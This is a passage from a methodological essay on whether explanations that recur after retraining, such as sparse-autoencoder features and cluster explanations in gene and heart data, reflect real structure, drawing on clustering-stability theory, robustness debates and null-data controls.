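Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ measures how well the features' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strength. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same tokens and equally strongly, so that ρ and r are both 1. At a cosine of 0.7 the error is 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25, and the cosine would have to be at least 0.875 to meet that limit. This calculation doesn't require running the rest of the model, and it wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, so an analyst can use it to screen matches.

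### Fifteen features instead of thousands

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, report much higher stability for a very small dictionary. They wanted to sort the sentences that a language model writes while solving problems into types of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a TopK autoencoder with 15 features on the averages. When they retrained it with five seeds, on average 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched at a cosine above 0.7 across the ten pairs of runs. The mean cosine was 0.886.

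The small dictionary is a plausible reason. GPT-2's autoencoders have 16,384 features for 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, which leaves many ways to divide up the same activations. Fifteen features in a space of thousands of dimensions can capture only the strongest patterns, and there may be few good ways to choose them. Venhoff and colleagues point out that Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries.

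But size doesn't have a consistent effect among large dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 and measured the unstable share:

| Language model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
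| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In layer 7 of GPT-2, a larger dictionary didn't raise the share of unstable features, although the share of stable features fell from 44.7% to 43.2%. In the same layer of Pythia, nearly half of the features were unstable at the largest dictionary size. Dictionary size alone can't explain these results.

The 15-feature autoencoder was also trained on sentence averages, unlike the others. Averaging removes much of the detail about individual words, where Gerasimov and colleagues found most of the instability. The texts are all of one kind, and the stability test covers only one of the study's nine language models. Training autoencoders with 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 features on the same sentence averages would separate the effect of size from the effects of the other differences.

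A small dictionary may also be stable but lose detail. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) mentions earlier findings that correlated features distort narrow dictionaries. For example, if checking a result and correcting a mistake usually occur together, a dictionary with room for only 15 features might merge them in every run. The list of features would then be stable, but it couldn't show that two sets of texts differ in only one of these behaviors.

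### Same difference, different names

If two sets of texts differ in unstable features, retraining the autoencoder can replace every name on the list while the underlying difference stays the same. Suppose that the first autoencoder uses features a, b and c for a three-dimensional part of the activation space, with each feature along one axis. The second uses features p, q and r, which point along

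(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

These three vectors also have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and span the same space. The highest cosine between a feature from the first autoencoder and one from the second is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of them reappears. Both autoencoders can reconstruct the average activations of two sets of texts perfectly:

| | a | b | c | p | q | r |
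|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Set B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

After the first training, the explanation is that feature a is more active in set A. After the second, the explanation is that features p and r are more active in set A and q is less active. The two lists share no features, and an automatic method would probably give p, q and r names unrelated to a's name. But 2p − q + 2r equals 3a, so the two lists add up to the same direction.

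An analyst can check for this by adding up the contributions of the unstable features on each list and comparing the sums. If the sums agree, the difference between the texts has survived and only its division into features has changed. Comparing only the subspaces would be a much weaker test in GPT-2, because the unstable features spread over hundreds of dimensions and many unrelated differences would fit inside the same subspace. Since the sum has no name, the analyst would have to interpret it as a direction, for instance by removing it from the activations.

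Unstable features contribute little overall, but this problem isn't necessarily rare. A feature active on 0.18% of tokens hardly affects the average reconstruction, yet it could be the main difference between two sets of texts that differ in surnames or spelling. For such a pair, most of the listed features might not reappear after retraining.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a dictionary of features that reappear. They pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and trained the result briefly on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder, and its explanations scored slightly higher (0.850 compared with 0.818). But even this brief training moved some features towards directions with lower reappearance rates, so an analyst should measure the rates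 again afterwards. The rates also apply only to new autoencoders trained on the same GPT-2, so testing whether the features would reappear in a retrained GPT-2 would require retraining the language model itself.

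## The argument from stability to real structure

Plumb and colleagues found that TGT recovered both the original and the planted differences after retraining. They call this "a strong indicator that TGT finds real patterns in the data". Their reasoning seems to have four steps:

1. The explanation recurs after retraining.
2. An accident of training would rarely recur.
3. A real difference usually would.
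4. Recurrence is therefore evidence of a real difference.

This argument isn't needed for the planted groups, because Plumb and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. It matters for the original groups, where the right answer is unknown. There is little evidence that the explanations of those groups recur after retraining. Even if they had stayed identical through a hundred retrainings, the inference from stability to real structure would still be open to question.

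### Four meanings of "real"

The heart data show how much the word "real" can cover. According to Plumb and colleagues, TGT found that the key difference between Groups 1 and 6 is sex, with men in Group 1 and women in Group 6. Heart disease is present in 57% of Group 1 and 88% of Group 6. The explanation could be real in any of these senses:

| Sense | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| This model | Changing the recorded sex, along with the other listed features, moves Group 1 patients to Group 6 on the map |
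| This sample | The patients in Group 1 are mostly men and those in Group 6 mostly women |
| The population | Heart patients in general form two such groups, which differ in sex |
| The causes | Sex is part of what makes patients fall into one group or the other |

Some researchers want only an explanation of the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. They require an explanation to describe the network and refer to real entities inside it. A sparse translation could meet a similar standard without being true of any patient. Plumb and colleagues want more, since they warn that what a model learns may not match the structure of the data.

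They support the heart explanation by noting that heart disease is the leading cause of death among women. This ranks causes of death within one sex and doesn't show that women are at greater risk than men. It is therefore weak support for the explanation as a claim about the population, and even weaker support for it as a causal claim.

Different kinds of retraining test different senses of real structure. Retraining with a new seed shows whether the explanation depends on one training run, but a quirk of these particular patients would return with every seed. Retraining on a new sample from the same hospitals tests whether the explanation holds for the population those hospitals serve. No retraining on the same kind of table tests causes, because the encoder receives only the values, not how they came about. For example, the mean difference is perfectly stable whenever the groups are. Yet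 in the four-variable dataset it always includes x4 for groups that differ in x1, although x1 and x2 produce the groups and x4 is only a noisy copy of x1.

### A stable explanation without clusters

Suppose that points are spread evenly over a rectangle 2 units long and 1 unit wide. The two features are a point's positions along the length and the width, and the encoder leaves them unchanged, so that r(x) = x. The data contain no clusters, since there are no gaps and no region is denser than another. An analyst nevertheless runs k-means with two groups. The algorithm tries to minimise the average squared distance between the points and the centre of their group:

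| Shape | Cut | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2-by-1 rectangle | Halves the length | 0.167 |
| 2-by-1 rectangle | Halves the width | 0.354 |
| 1-by-1 square | Halves the length | 0.104 |
| 1-by-1 square | Halves the width | 0.104 |

On the rectangle, k-means cuts across the long side from almost any start. Even if it starts near the other cut, the slightest tilt in the dividing line grows with each step until the line cuts across the long side. Cuts fitted to two separate samples of 1,000 points would assign roughly 1% of the points differently. That corresponds to an adjusted Rand index of about 0.96, well above the 0.8 that Yousef and colleagues required before they accepted subtypes of retinal cells.

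The explanation is just as stable. The mean difference is about 1 in length and 0 in width, whichever sample the analyst draws, and TGT with a small λ would give nearly the same shift. A shift of 1 in length moves one half of the rectangle exactly onto the other, so the explanation's correctness and coverage would also be almost perfect.

On the square, the two cuts fit equally well, and the sample and the starting centres determine which one k-means finds. If two runs find different cuts, they agree on only half of the points, which is no better than chance. The explanation then changes from a difference of 0.5 in length to a difference of 0.5 in width. Neither shape contains clusters, so the difference in stability comes from the shapes' proportions.

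The rectangle's explanation is true, since the two halves do differ by 1 in length, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there are two kinds of points. An analyst would probably not draw two groups on a plot of the rectangle, so the example applies most directly to groups defined by an algorithm, as in the rewritten version of TGT that Reijnaers and colleagues tested. Groups drawn by hand are safer only if the gaps between them come from the data, and some maps show separate clusters where other methods, applied to the same cells, show a continuous path.

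### Results on clustering stability

The rectangle is an instance of a general result. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál's *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) studied algorithms that choose the clustering that minimizes an objective function, such as the average squared distance in k-means. They measured instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples, and asked how it behaves as the sample size goes to infinity.

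If a single clustering has the lowest cost for the whole distribution, the instability falls to zero as the sample grows. The algorithm then picks a clustering whose cost is close to the minimum, and any such clustering must resemble the best one, so two large samples produce similar clusterings. If several clusterings tie for the lowest cost because the distribution is symmetric, chance differences between samples determine which one the algorithm picks, and it stays unstable. The first paper left open whether ties without symmetry also cause instability. *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, a sequel by Ben-David, Pál and Simon, answered this for k-means by showing that stability depends only on the number of optimal solutions.

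This result does not depend on the number of true clusters. On a uniform interval, for example, the best division into *k* groups is always *k* equal pieces, so k-means is stable for any *k*. Ben-David and colleagues also consider points spread evenly within two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With *k* = 3, k-means has to split one of them. If both intervals hold equal shares of the data, splitting either one is equally good, so the clustering is unstable. If one holds slightly more, splitting that one is best, and the clustering becomes stable even though two groups would be the sensible choice.

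The amount of data this takes depends on the imbalance. If the intervals hold 49% and 51% of the data, a rough calculation suggests that the clustering would split the smaller interval about 45% of the time with samples of 100 points, about 10% of the time with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000. So the same unsuitable clustering would look unstable in a small study and stable in a large one.

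Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is a poor tool for choosing the number of clusters. In *Clustering stability*, a review of the theory, von Luxburg (2010) called the interpretation of their 2006 theorem "distressing" but attributed much of it to the idealised assumption that the algorithm always finds the global optimum. Real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a local optimum.

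Von Luxburg therefore separates two sources of instability. A boundary can "jitter", shifting slightly from sample to sample, or the algorithm can "jump" to a quite different solution. She suspects that jumping matters more in practice. Suppose the data form two well-separated clumps. With two centres and sensibly chosen starting points, k-means finds the clumps reliably. With three centres, it splits each clump about half of the time, so the instability is a sign that there is one group too many. The proof covers only two normal distributions on a line, though she expects the pattern to hold more widely when clusters are compact and there are around ten of them, not a hundred.

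Even so, a clustering can be stable even if it has too few groups. In one of her examples, the data form three clumps of equal size and k-means is set to find two groups. It nearly always merges the same two clumps, so the result is stable but wrong.

The distinction between jitter and jumps doesn't solve the problem of the rectangle either. Jumps occur because k-means can distribute its starting centres among the clumps in several ways. A rectangle is a single clump, so there is only one way to distribute two centres, and jumps can't occur.

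Jitter is more informative here. In *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, Shamir and Tishby try to explain why stability often works in practice when theory implies that almost any clustering becomes stable with enough data. They look at how fast the instability disappears as the sample grows, an approach they developed further in *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering* (2010). For k-means with a single best solution, the instability multiplied by √n, where *n* is the sample size, settles at a value that depends on the number of groups.

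In the rectangle, the share of points that change groups between two samples falls from about 1% with 1,000 points to about 0.1% with 100,000. Multiplied by √n, where n is the number of points, this share stays near 0.35. If the data formed two clumps with a wide empty gap between them, the value would be 0, because no points would lie near the boundary. The rescaled score therefore separates the two cases, but an analyst would have to measure a disagreement of 1% accurately to see the difference, and would take a plain stability score of 0.96 as a success.

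Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) prove that the share of points in a narrow band around the cluster boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be. High instability is therefore a sign that boundaries run through crowded regions. But stable clusterings can have such boundaries too, and they construct examples. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and expects stable boundaries to lie in sparse regions in most real data. The rectangle is a simple exception if the analyst looks only at the raw score.

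She also warns that if the data barely change between runs, a clustering algorithm will always give the same result, which she calls trivial stability. Retraining on the same table with a new seed doesn't change the data. In the planted-group experiment, the enlarged datasets still contained every original point, so any quirk of the original sample had a good chance of reappearing.

### How much recurrence can raise a probability

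The four-step argument covers only accidents of training and real differences. A third possibility is a **shared artefact**, a pattern that recurs in every retraining only because the trainings share data, model design or procedure. The cut through the rectangle is one example. Another is the split Yousef and colleagues found among rods, which seemed partly to reflect how well the experiment had measured each cell.

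Bayes' theorem shows how recurrence changes the probability of each of the three possibilities. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.3 that an explanation describes a real difference, 0.4 that it is an accident of training, and 0.3 that it is a shared artefact. The chance that the explanation recurs after retraining is 0.9 for a real difference, 0.1 for an accident and 0.9 for a shared artefact. These numbers are invented, but they favour the argument, because accidents rarely recur and real differences usually do.

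To update the probabilities after one recurrence, the analyst multiplies each possibility's starting probability by the chance of recurrence if that possibility is true. The products are 0.27, 0.04 and 0.27, and dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives the new probabilities. The analyst repeats the calculation for each further retraining, assuming that the retrainings are independent given which of the three possibilities is true.

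| Result | Real difference | Accident | Shared artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining yet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Returns in one retraining | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Returns in two out of two | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Returns in ten out of ten | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fails to return in one retraining | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

The first recurrence nearly rules out an accident and raises the probability of a real difference from 0.30 to 0.47. Further retrainings of the same kind hardly help, because a real difference and a shared artefact recur equally often. Their probabilities therefore keep the same ratio, and the probability of a real difference can never exceed 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.5. This ceiling depends on the probability the analyst gave to a shared artefact before any retraining. If that had been 0.1 instead of 0.3, the ceiling would be 0.75.

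The other premises matter too. An accidental difference may recur often if training can converge to only a few solutions. When k-means fits three centres to two clumps, it splits one of them, and each clump is the one split in about half of the runs. If accidental differences recur with probability 0.5, one recurrence would leave the probability of a real difference at 0.36 and that of an accidental one at 0.27.

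Real differences may also recur less often than the argument assumes, for instance because a sparse explanation can switch between correlated genes. Suppose a real difference recurs only half the time, while a shared artefact still recurs 90% of the time. One recurrence then raises the probability of a shared artefact to 0.59 and that of a real difference only to 0.33. The most stable genes on a list would then warrant extra suspicion.

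A different kind of test can help distinguish a real difference from a shared artefact. Suppose an explanation has recurred once, and the analyst then changes something that the suspected artefact depends on. The explanation would now return with probability 0.8 if it reflects a real difference, 0.2 if it reflects a shared artefact and 0.1 if it was an accident. If it does return, the probability of a real difference rises from 0.47 to 0.79, which is higher than any number of new seeds could raise it.

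### The debate about robustness in science

Philosophers of science also debate when agreement between different methods is evidence. They call a result robust if scientists obtain it in several ways. William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) traces the idea back to Aristotle, but much of the modern debate starts with the population biologist Richard Levins. In 1966, Levins worried that a result from a simplified model might depend on the simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result is less likely to depend on one model's simplifications if all the models lead to something similar.

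Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the models Levins compares aren't independent, because his procedure requires them to share an assumption. If one model gives a result, the others are more likely to give it too. The objection is stronger for retrained encoders, because Levins at least varied the simplifications, whereas two encoders that differ only in their seeds share every deliberate choice.

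Wimsatt required only that the methods fail independently. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of being misleading, all of them mislead together with probability pⁿ, which is about 0.002 for five methods and *p* = 0.3. Retraining doesn't lower the probability in this way when the likely failure is an artefact shared by every encoder. If such an artefact has a probability of 0.3, all five encoders mislead together with a probability of 0.3.

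In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that even independent failure is too strict a requirement, because some of the best examples in science don't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected a property of that plant's pollen, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then ruled out vital forces by finding the same motion in powdered minerals. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. The movement of molecules in the liquid eventually explained it.

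Brown's experiments had a lot in common, including the water and the way he suspended the particles, so they could all have misled him for the same reason. They were still convincing because each change he made eliminated a particular rival explanation. Schupbach suggests in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that this is the kind of diversity that matters.

This account fits the probability example well. The test decided between the explanations because it would probably have failed if the rival one were true. A new seed can rule out the starting weights as an explanation, and a new sample can rule out the peculiarities of the old one. Neither can rule out an effect of the measuring procedure or the encoder's design. An analyst who adds a twentieth seed after nineteen successes is doing much what Brown would have done if he had kept examining the first plant's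 pollen.

The history of the mesosome, which Schupbach also mentions, shows the danger. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, which biologists named the mesosome. They later found that it appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, and concluded that the preparation had created it. More micrographs of samples prepared in the same way would have kept supporting the belief that the structure was real.

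It is less clear how far this reasoning extends from experiments to models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is between models. Other philosophers hold that agreement between theoretical models can suggest hypotheses but can't justify them. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, takes a middle position, describing robustness as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

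Trained encoders fall somewhere between experiments and theoretical models. They process real measurements, as an instrument does, but every retraining on the same table uses the same measurements. Ten such encoders are much like ten people examining one photograph. Their agreement can still count as limited evidence. Lehtinen argues that agreement between models can confirm a result indirectly without making it highly probable in absolute terms. The rise from 0.30 to 0.47, for example, supports the result but falls well short of a reason to believe it.

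### When an explanation fails to return

A more cautious view treats stability as necessary but not sufficient. The statistician Bin Yu has argued that scientific findings should at least be stable under reasonable changes to the data and the model, and her later work with Karl Kumbier names stability, predictability and computability as principles for data science. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* similarly argues that an interpretation is unlikely to be reliable if small changes alter it drastically. It defines reliability as agreement with the truth, but uses stability as a practical substitute because researchers can rarely check this agreement.

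This avoids the problem of shared artefacts because it draws no conclusion from success. But failure is strong evidence against a real difference only if the method would usually find a real difference again. In the probability example, a single failure reduced the probability of a real difference from 0.30 to 0.07. If real differences recurred only half of the time, the same failure would reduce it to 0.28.

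Explanations can change after retraining even when the underlying structure is real. Von Luxburg gives an example with three real clumps, one holding 60% of the data and the others 20% each. K-means with two groups sometimes merges one pair of clumps and sometimes another, so the groups and their explanations change. Correlated features can also replace each other in a sparse explanation, as in encoders A and B. Similarly, the unstable features of sparse autoencoders often span a similar space after each training, even when the individual features don't return.

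In these cases, instability is evidence against the particular list but not against there being a difference. If retraining replaces one gene with another that rises and falls with it, a biologist has little reason to single out either gene, but good reason to think that the cells differ in something both genes reflect. A claim can therefore survive retraining at one level of detail and fail at a finer one, and an analyst should report the level at which it stops recurring.

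Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that failing to find robustness can also be valuable. For example, the mesosome's disappearance was informative because biologists knew what they had changed. If an explanation fails when only the seed has changed, the failure shows that the explanation depends on random choices in training, but not which ones or why.

### Stability and faithfulness to the model

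TGT is meant to explain the encoder *r*, so Plumb and colleagues expect its explanations to change if *r* identifies different structure after retraining. This expectation conflicts with treating stability as a sign of quality, because a method that ignores *r*, such as taking the mean difference between two fixed groups, can be perfectly stable.

What a stable or changed explanation says about the method depends on whether the encoders themselves changed:

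| | Explanation returns | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoders respond to the same features** | Expected from a faithful method | Randomness in the search, or a near tie between features |
| **Encoders respond to different features** | The method ignores the encoder, or the change doesn't affect these two groups | Expected from a faithful method, but it remains unclear which encoder fits the data better |

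A stable explanation could come from a faithful method applied to similar encoders or from an insensitive method applied to different ones. An analyst can tell which by changing one feature at a time and measuring how far points move on each map.

Plumb and colleagues conclude that both the representation and the explanations are stable, which would put their results in the top left cell. If they are right, the explanations are stable largely because the encoder is. Their stability then supports a claim about the data only if the encoder's structure comes from the data and not from the encoder's design. In an appendix, they call the question of whether *r* has learned meaningful structure "largely orthogonal" to their work, because practitioners already rely on such representations and have sometimes verified them. But their claim about real patterns depends on the answer to that question.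 Outside checks, such as staining tissue for marker genes, can partly answer it, and retraining can't replace them.

Faithfulness isn't a simple standard either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams explained the same model using incompatible mechanisms, and both explanations seemed valid. Retraining the model would not have shown which team was right about the original one.

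The better standard depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who needs to understand one particular encoder, perhaps because a laboratory already uses it to sort cells, should prefer the explanation that fits that encoder, even if no other training run reproduces it. But if the analyst wants to learn about the cells, a gene that matters to only one encoder out of ten is a poor candidate for the next experiment, however accurately TGT has described that encoder.

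## Controls and the design of a full test

To test whether a stable explanation reflects a real difference between clusters or has some other cause, an analyst can change whatever that other cause depends on and check whether the same explanation still appears.

| Rival to a real difference | Control | Result that points to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accident of the seed | Retrain on the same data with new seeds | The explanation changes |
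| Accident of the sample | Retrain on disjoint halves of the data | The halves give different explanations |
| Structure made by the method | Retrain on null data, made by permuting each feature column independently | Equally stable explanations appear |
| Model design | Change the architecture or the objective | The explanation returns only with one design |
| Confound, such as the laboratory | Train on each source separately | The explanation disappears within a source |
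| Explanation blind to the data | Plant one difference and remove another | The explanation doesn't respond |

Training the encoders on disjoint halves of the data, rather than overlapping subsets, prevents the same few unusual cells from affecting both. If the encoders also get different seeds, one comparison tests the explanation against changes in both the cells and the seed, and the analyst needs a separate seed test only if the explanation doesn't reappear. However, small groups may disappear when an encoder is trained on only half of the cells.

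Differences in equipment and chemicals between laboratories can shift the measured expression of many genes at once. If most Group 3 cells came from one laboratory and most Group 17 cells from another, the difference between the laboratories would reappear with every seed and in both halves. Training on data from one laboratory at a time removes this difference. That is impossible when nearly all of a group's cells come from one laboratory, as with two of the bipolar cell types in the mouse retina atlas, and only new data would help in those cases.

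### Word vectors trained on shuffled books

Research on how words change meaning provides a clear example of retraining on null data. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near a given word, so words with similar uses have similar vectors. To measure how much a word's meaning has changed, researchers compute separate vectors for each decade and take the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's vectors in successive decades. Hamilton and colleagues used this method in 2016 to propose a law that frequent words change less than rare ones.

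In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested this law on English fiction from 1900 to 1999. They sampled 10 million five-word sequences per year and grouped them by decade. For the control, they shuffled the sequences among the decades, so every "decade" contained text from the whole century. No word could change meaning between these samples, but the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

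| Measure | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variance in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| The same, without compressing the vectors | 8% | 0% |

The law appeared almost as strongly in text where no change was possible. The reason is that any two samples of text give slightly different vectors for the same word. If x and y are vectors of length 1 from two independent samples of the same text, the expected distance between them is

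E[1 − x·y] = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

The right side is the total sampling noise in the vector, so the measured change is positive even if the meaning stays the same. Rare words have noisier vectors because fewer sentences contain them, so they seem to change more.

Dubossarsky and colleagues traced the effect through the steps of the method, using 30 samples, all from 1999. With raw counts of neighbouring words, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915. A standard reweighting of the counts weakened it to −0.295. Compressing the vectors to 300 dimensions brought it back to −0.793, because this distorted rare words more than frequent ones. These results are for vectors based on counts. They mention similar results for word2vec, a neural method, only in a footnote.

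Retraining on the real decades would have kept confirming the law. Two controls exposed the problem, one that shuffled the data and one that left the compression out of the model. The law may still be partly true, since frequency explained 11 percentage points more of the variance in the real decades than in the shuffled ones, and Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably plays a small role. The useful comparison is therefore between the size of an effect in the real data and its size in the null data.

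They also checked that their control was suitable. Measured change was smaller and less variable in the shuffled text than in the real text, and it stayed level across the decades. An analyst with permuted gene data could similarly confirm that permutation kept each gene's average and spread but removed the correlations between genes.

### Groups tested on the data that defined them

Clustering can create false differences even without a learned representation. Suppose an analyst draws 100 values from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and divides them at the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, a difference of 1.6. A classical test assumes that the analyst chose the groups without looking at the values. Under that assumption, the standard error is 0.2, so the difference is eight standard errors. The p-value, the probability of a difference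 at least this large between groups with equal true averages, is about 10⁻¹⁵, even though all the values came from the same distribution.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed this by simulating 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution. They divided each dataset into three clusters, and the classical test produced far too many small p-values. In a similar simulation by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, classical 90% confidence intervals were least reliable when the evidence for groups was weakest. They contained the true difference in 37% of datasets without real clusters, 86% with a moderate signal and 91% with a strong one.

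Splitting the sample doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one half of the points, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its nearest neighbours, and tested the difference between clusters in that second half. The p-values were still far too small, because the assignment used the same values that the test compared. In the example with 100 values, a cut near 0 would again produce a difference of about 1.6 in new data. The same explanation can therefore appear in both halves even if there is only one population.

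**Selective inference** corrects the p-value by comparing the observed difference only with datasets that would have led to the same clusters. Gao and colleagues do this by mathematically pushing two clusters together or pulling them apart, and finding the distances at which the algorithm still detects both. In one of their illustrations, the cluster centres are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The corrected p-value is then

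p = P(distance ≥ 4) / P(distance ≥ 2.8)

where both probabilities assume equal true averages. If they were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, the classical p-value would be 0.0001 but the corrected one 0.05.

The method assumes independent normal noise of the same known size in every feature, which gene data rarely have. It can also lack power. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this kind of correction can produce extremely wide confidence intervals when an algorithm only just selected a result. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering to gain power, and repeats the randomised clustering to see whether the estimated number of clusters is stable. The most relevant version for lists of genes is in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023), which tests one feature at a time.

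Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, extended that test to clusters in a learned representation. They trained an autoencoder on 8,237 memory T cells, a type of immune cell, and used it to divide 1,500 other memory T cells into three clusters. For each pair of clusters, they tested 1,000 genes:

| Cells | Significant genes, classical test | Significant genes, corrected test |
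|---|---|---|
| One cell type | 426 to 717 | 34 to 99 |
| Three cell types | 452 to 732 | 279 to 699 |

The correction removed most of the apparent differences within one cell type but kept many of those between types. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 genes would pass by chance, so even the corrected lists for one cell type may be mostly false positives. Some differences within the type may also be real, because memory T cells can be in different states.

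The theory requires an encoder trained on separate data, so it doesn't cover the workflow of Plumb and colleagues, who trained theirs on the cells they explained. An analyst could meet this requirement by setting cells aside before training. In the simulations in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, stable features remained detectable when few samples were left for testing, but not when few were left for learning, so most of the data should be used to train the encoder.

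**Data thinning** avoids this requirement by splitting each measurement instead of the set of cells. If a gene's counts follow a Poisson distribution, the analyst can assign every counted molecule to one of two tables at random, so a count of 10 might become 6 and 4. For a normal measurement Y with known variance σ², Neufeld and colleagues give the formulas

Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = Y − Y₁

where ε is the share of information that goes into the first part, and ζ is random noise with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². In both cases the two parts are independent. The analyst can train the encoder and find the groups in the first table, then compare the groups in the second. Because every cell appears in both tables, there is no need to reassign cells, and noise that helped to create the groups doesn't carry over.

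Thinning works only if the assumed distribution is right. Gene data often have more zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) develops a way to split such counts for testing differences between clusters.

Even a valid test can't establish that there are separate kinds of cells. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that a valid difference between selected clusters isn't automatically a difference between underlying biological populations. For example, thinning would confirm the difference in length between the two halves of the evenly filled rectangle, even though the rectangle has no clusters.

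### Retraining on null data

To make null data from a table of cells, the analyst randomly shuffles each gene's values among the cells, separately for each gene. Each gene keeps its values, but the genes no longer vary together. The analyst then trains, clusters, explains, retrains and scores as before. If the null explanations are as stable as the real ones, stability is not evidence of a pattern across genes.

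This would show that k-means splits the rectangle even though it contains no separate groups. The points' positions along its length and width were independent from the start, so the permuted points fill the same rectangle and k-means cuts it in the same place.

Groups that come from a single feature can survive permutation. In the four-variable dataset, x1, x2 and x4 each lie near 0 or 1, so permuting them turns four groups into eight. Permuted heart data would still contain men and women, and an encoder might still separate them. An explanation based on sex could then be just as stable in the null data, which would suggest that its stability doesn't depend on a wider pattern in the patients' measurements. The groups in the real data could still differ in sex.

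Permutation can also be too easy a test. Suppose the points are spread evenly along a narrow diagonal band. K-means cuts across the band every time, but permuting the two features turns the band into a square, which k-means may cut in either direction. The band's explanation therefore looks much more stable than the null, even though the band has no separate groups. A second null dataset, drawn from one normal distribution with the same averages, variances and correlations as the real data, solves this because it is also long and narrow, so k-means cuts it reliably too. Permuted data are enough to test a claim that genes vary together, but a claim about separate cell types should rest on explanations that are more stable than those from both kinds of null data.

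Different confounds need different controls. In the rods that Yousef and colleagues clustered, one group had many more detected RNA molecules per cell, which tends to raise the counts of most genes together. Permutation destroys this pattern, so an explanation based on it could easily beat the null. A better control would be to randomly reduce every cell to the same number of molecules before retraining. For laboratory effects, the analyst can permute each gene separately within each laboratory. This keeps the differences between laboratories but breaks up most other patterns, so any explanation that reappears may come from those differences.

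The experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues with a randomly initialised GPT-2 follows a similar logic but randomises the language model instead of the data.

### Removing a difference

Researchers can plant a difference to check whether a method finds it, or remove one to check whether the method stops reporting it. They use related tests on saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that influence a model's prediction. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* describes a framework that measures how these maps change when researchers permute the labels or randomise the model's parameters.

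To test an explanation of a difference between two groups, the analyst shifts the values of the explanation's features in one group until both groups have the same averages. The analyst then retrains the encoder, keeping the group labels fixed, and runs the explanation method again. The shifted features should no longer appear in the explanation. Other features may replace them, which would mean that the first explanation was incomplete but not wrong.

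TGT can fail this test. In the four-variable dataset, Group 0 has x1 and x4 near 1, and Group 1 has both near 0. Suppose the analyst raises x1 by 1 throughout Group 1, so that the groups now differ only in x4. If the first coordinate of the retrained encoder is

0.6x1 + 0.4x4

Group 0 lies at 1.0 and Group 1 at 0.6. TGT can close this gap by lowering x4 by 1 or x1 by 0.67. With λ close to zero, it lowers x1 because that change is smaller. This explanation is correct for the encoder but wrong as a description of the data, because the groups have the same average x1.

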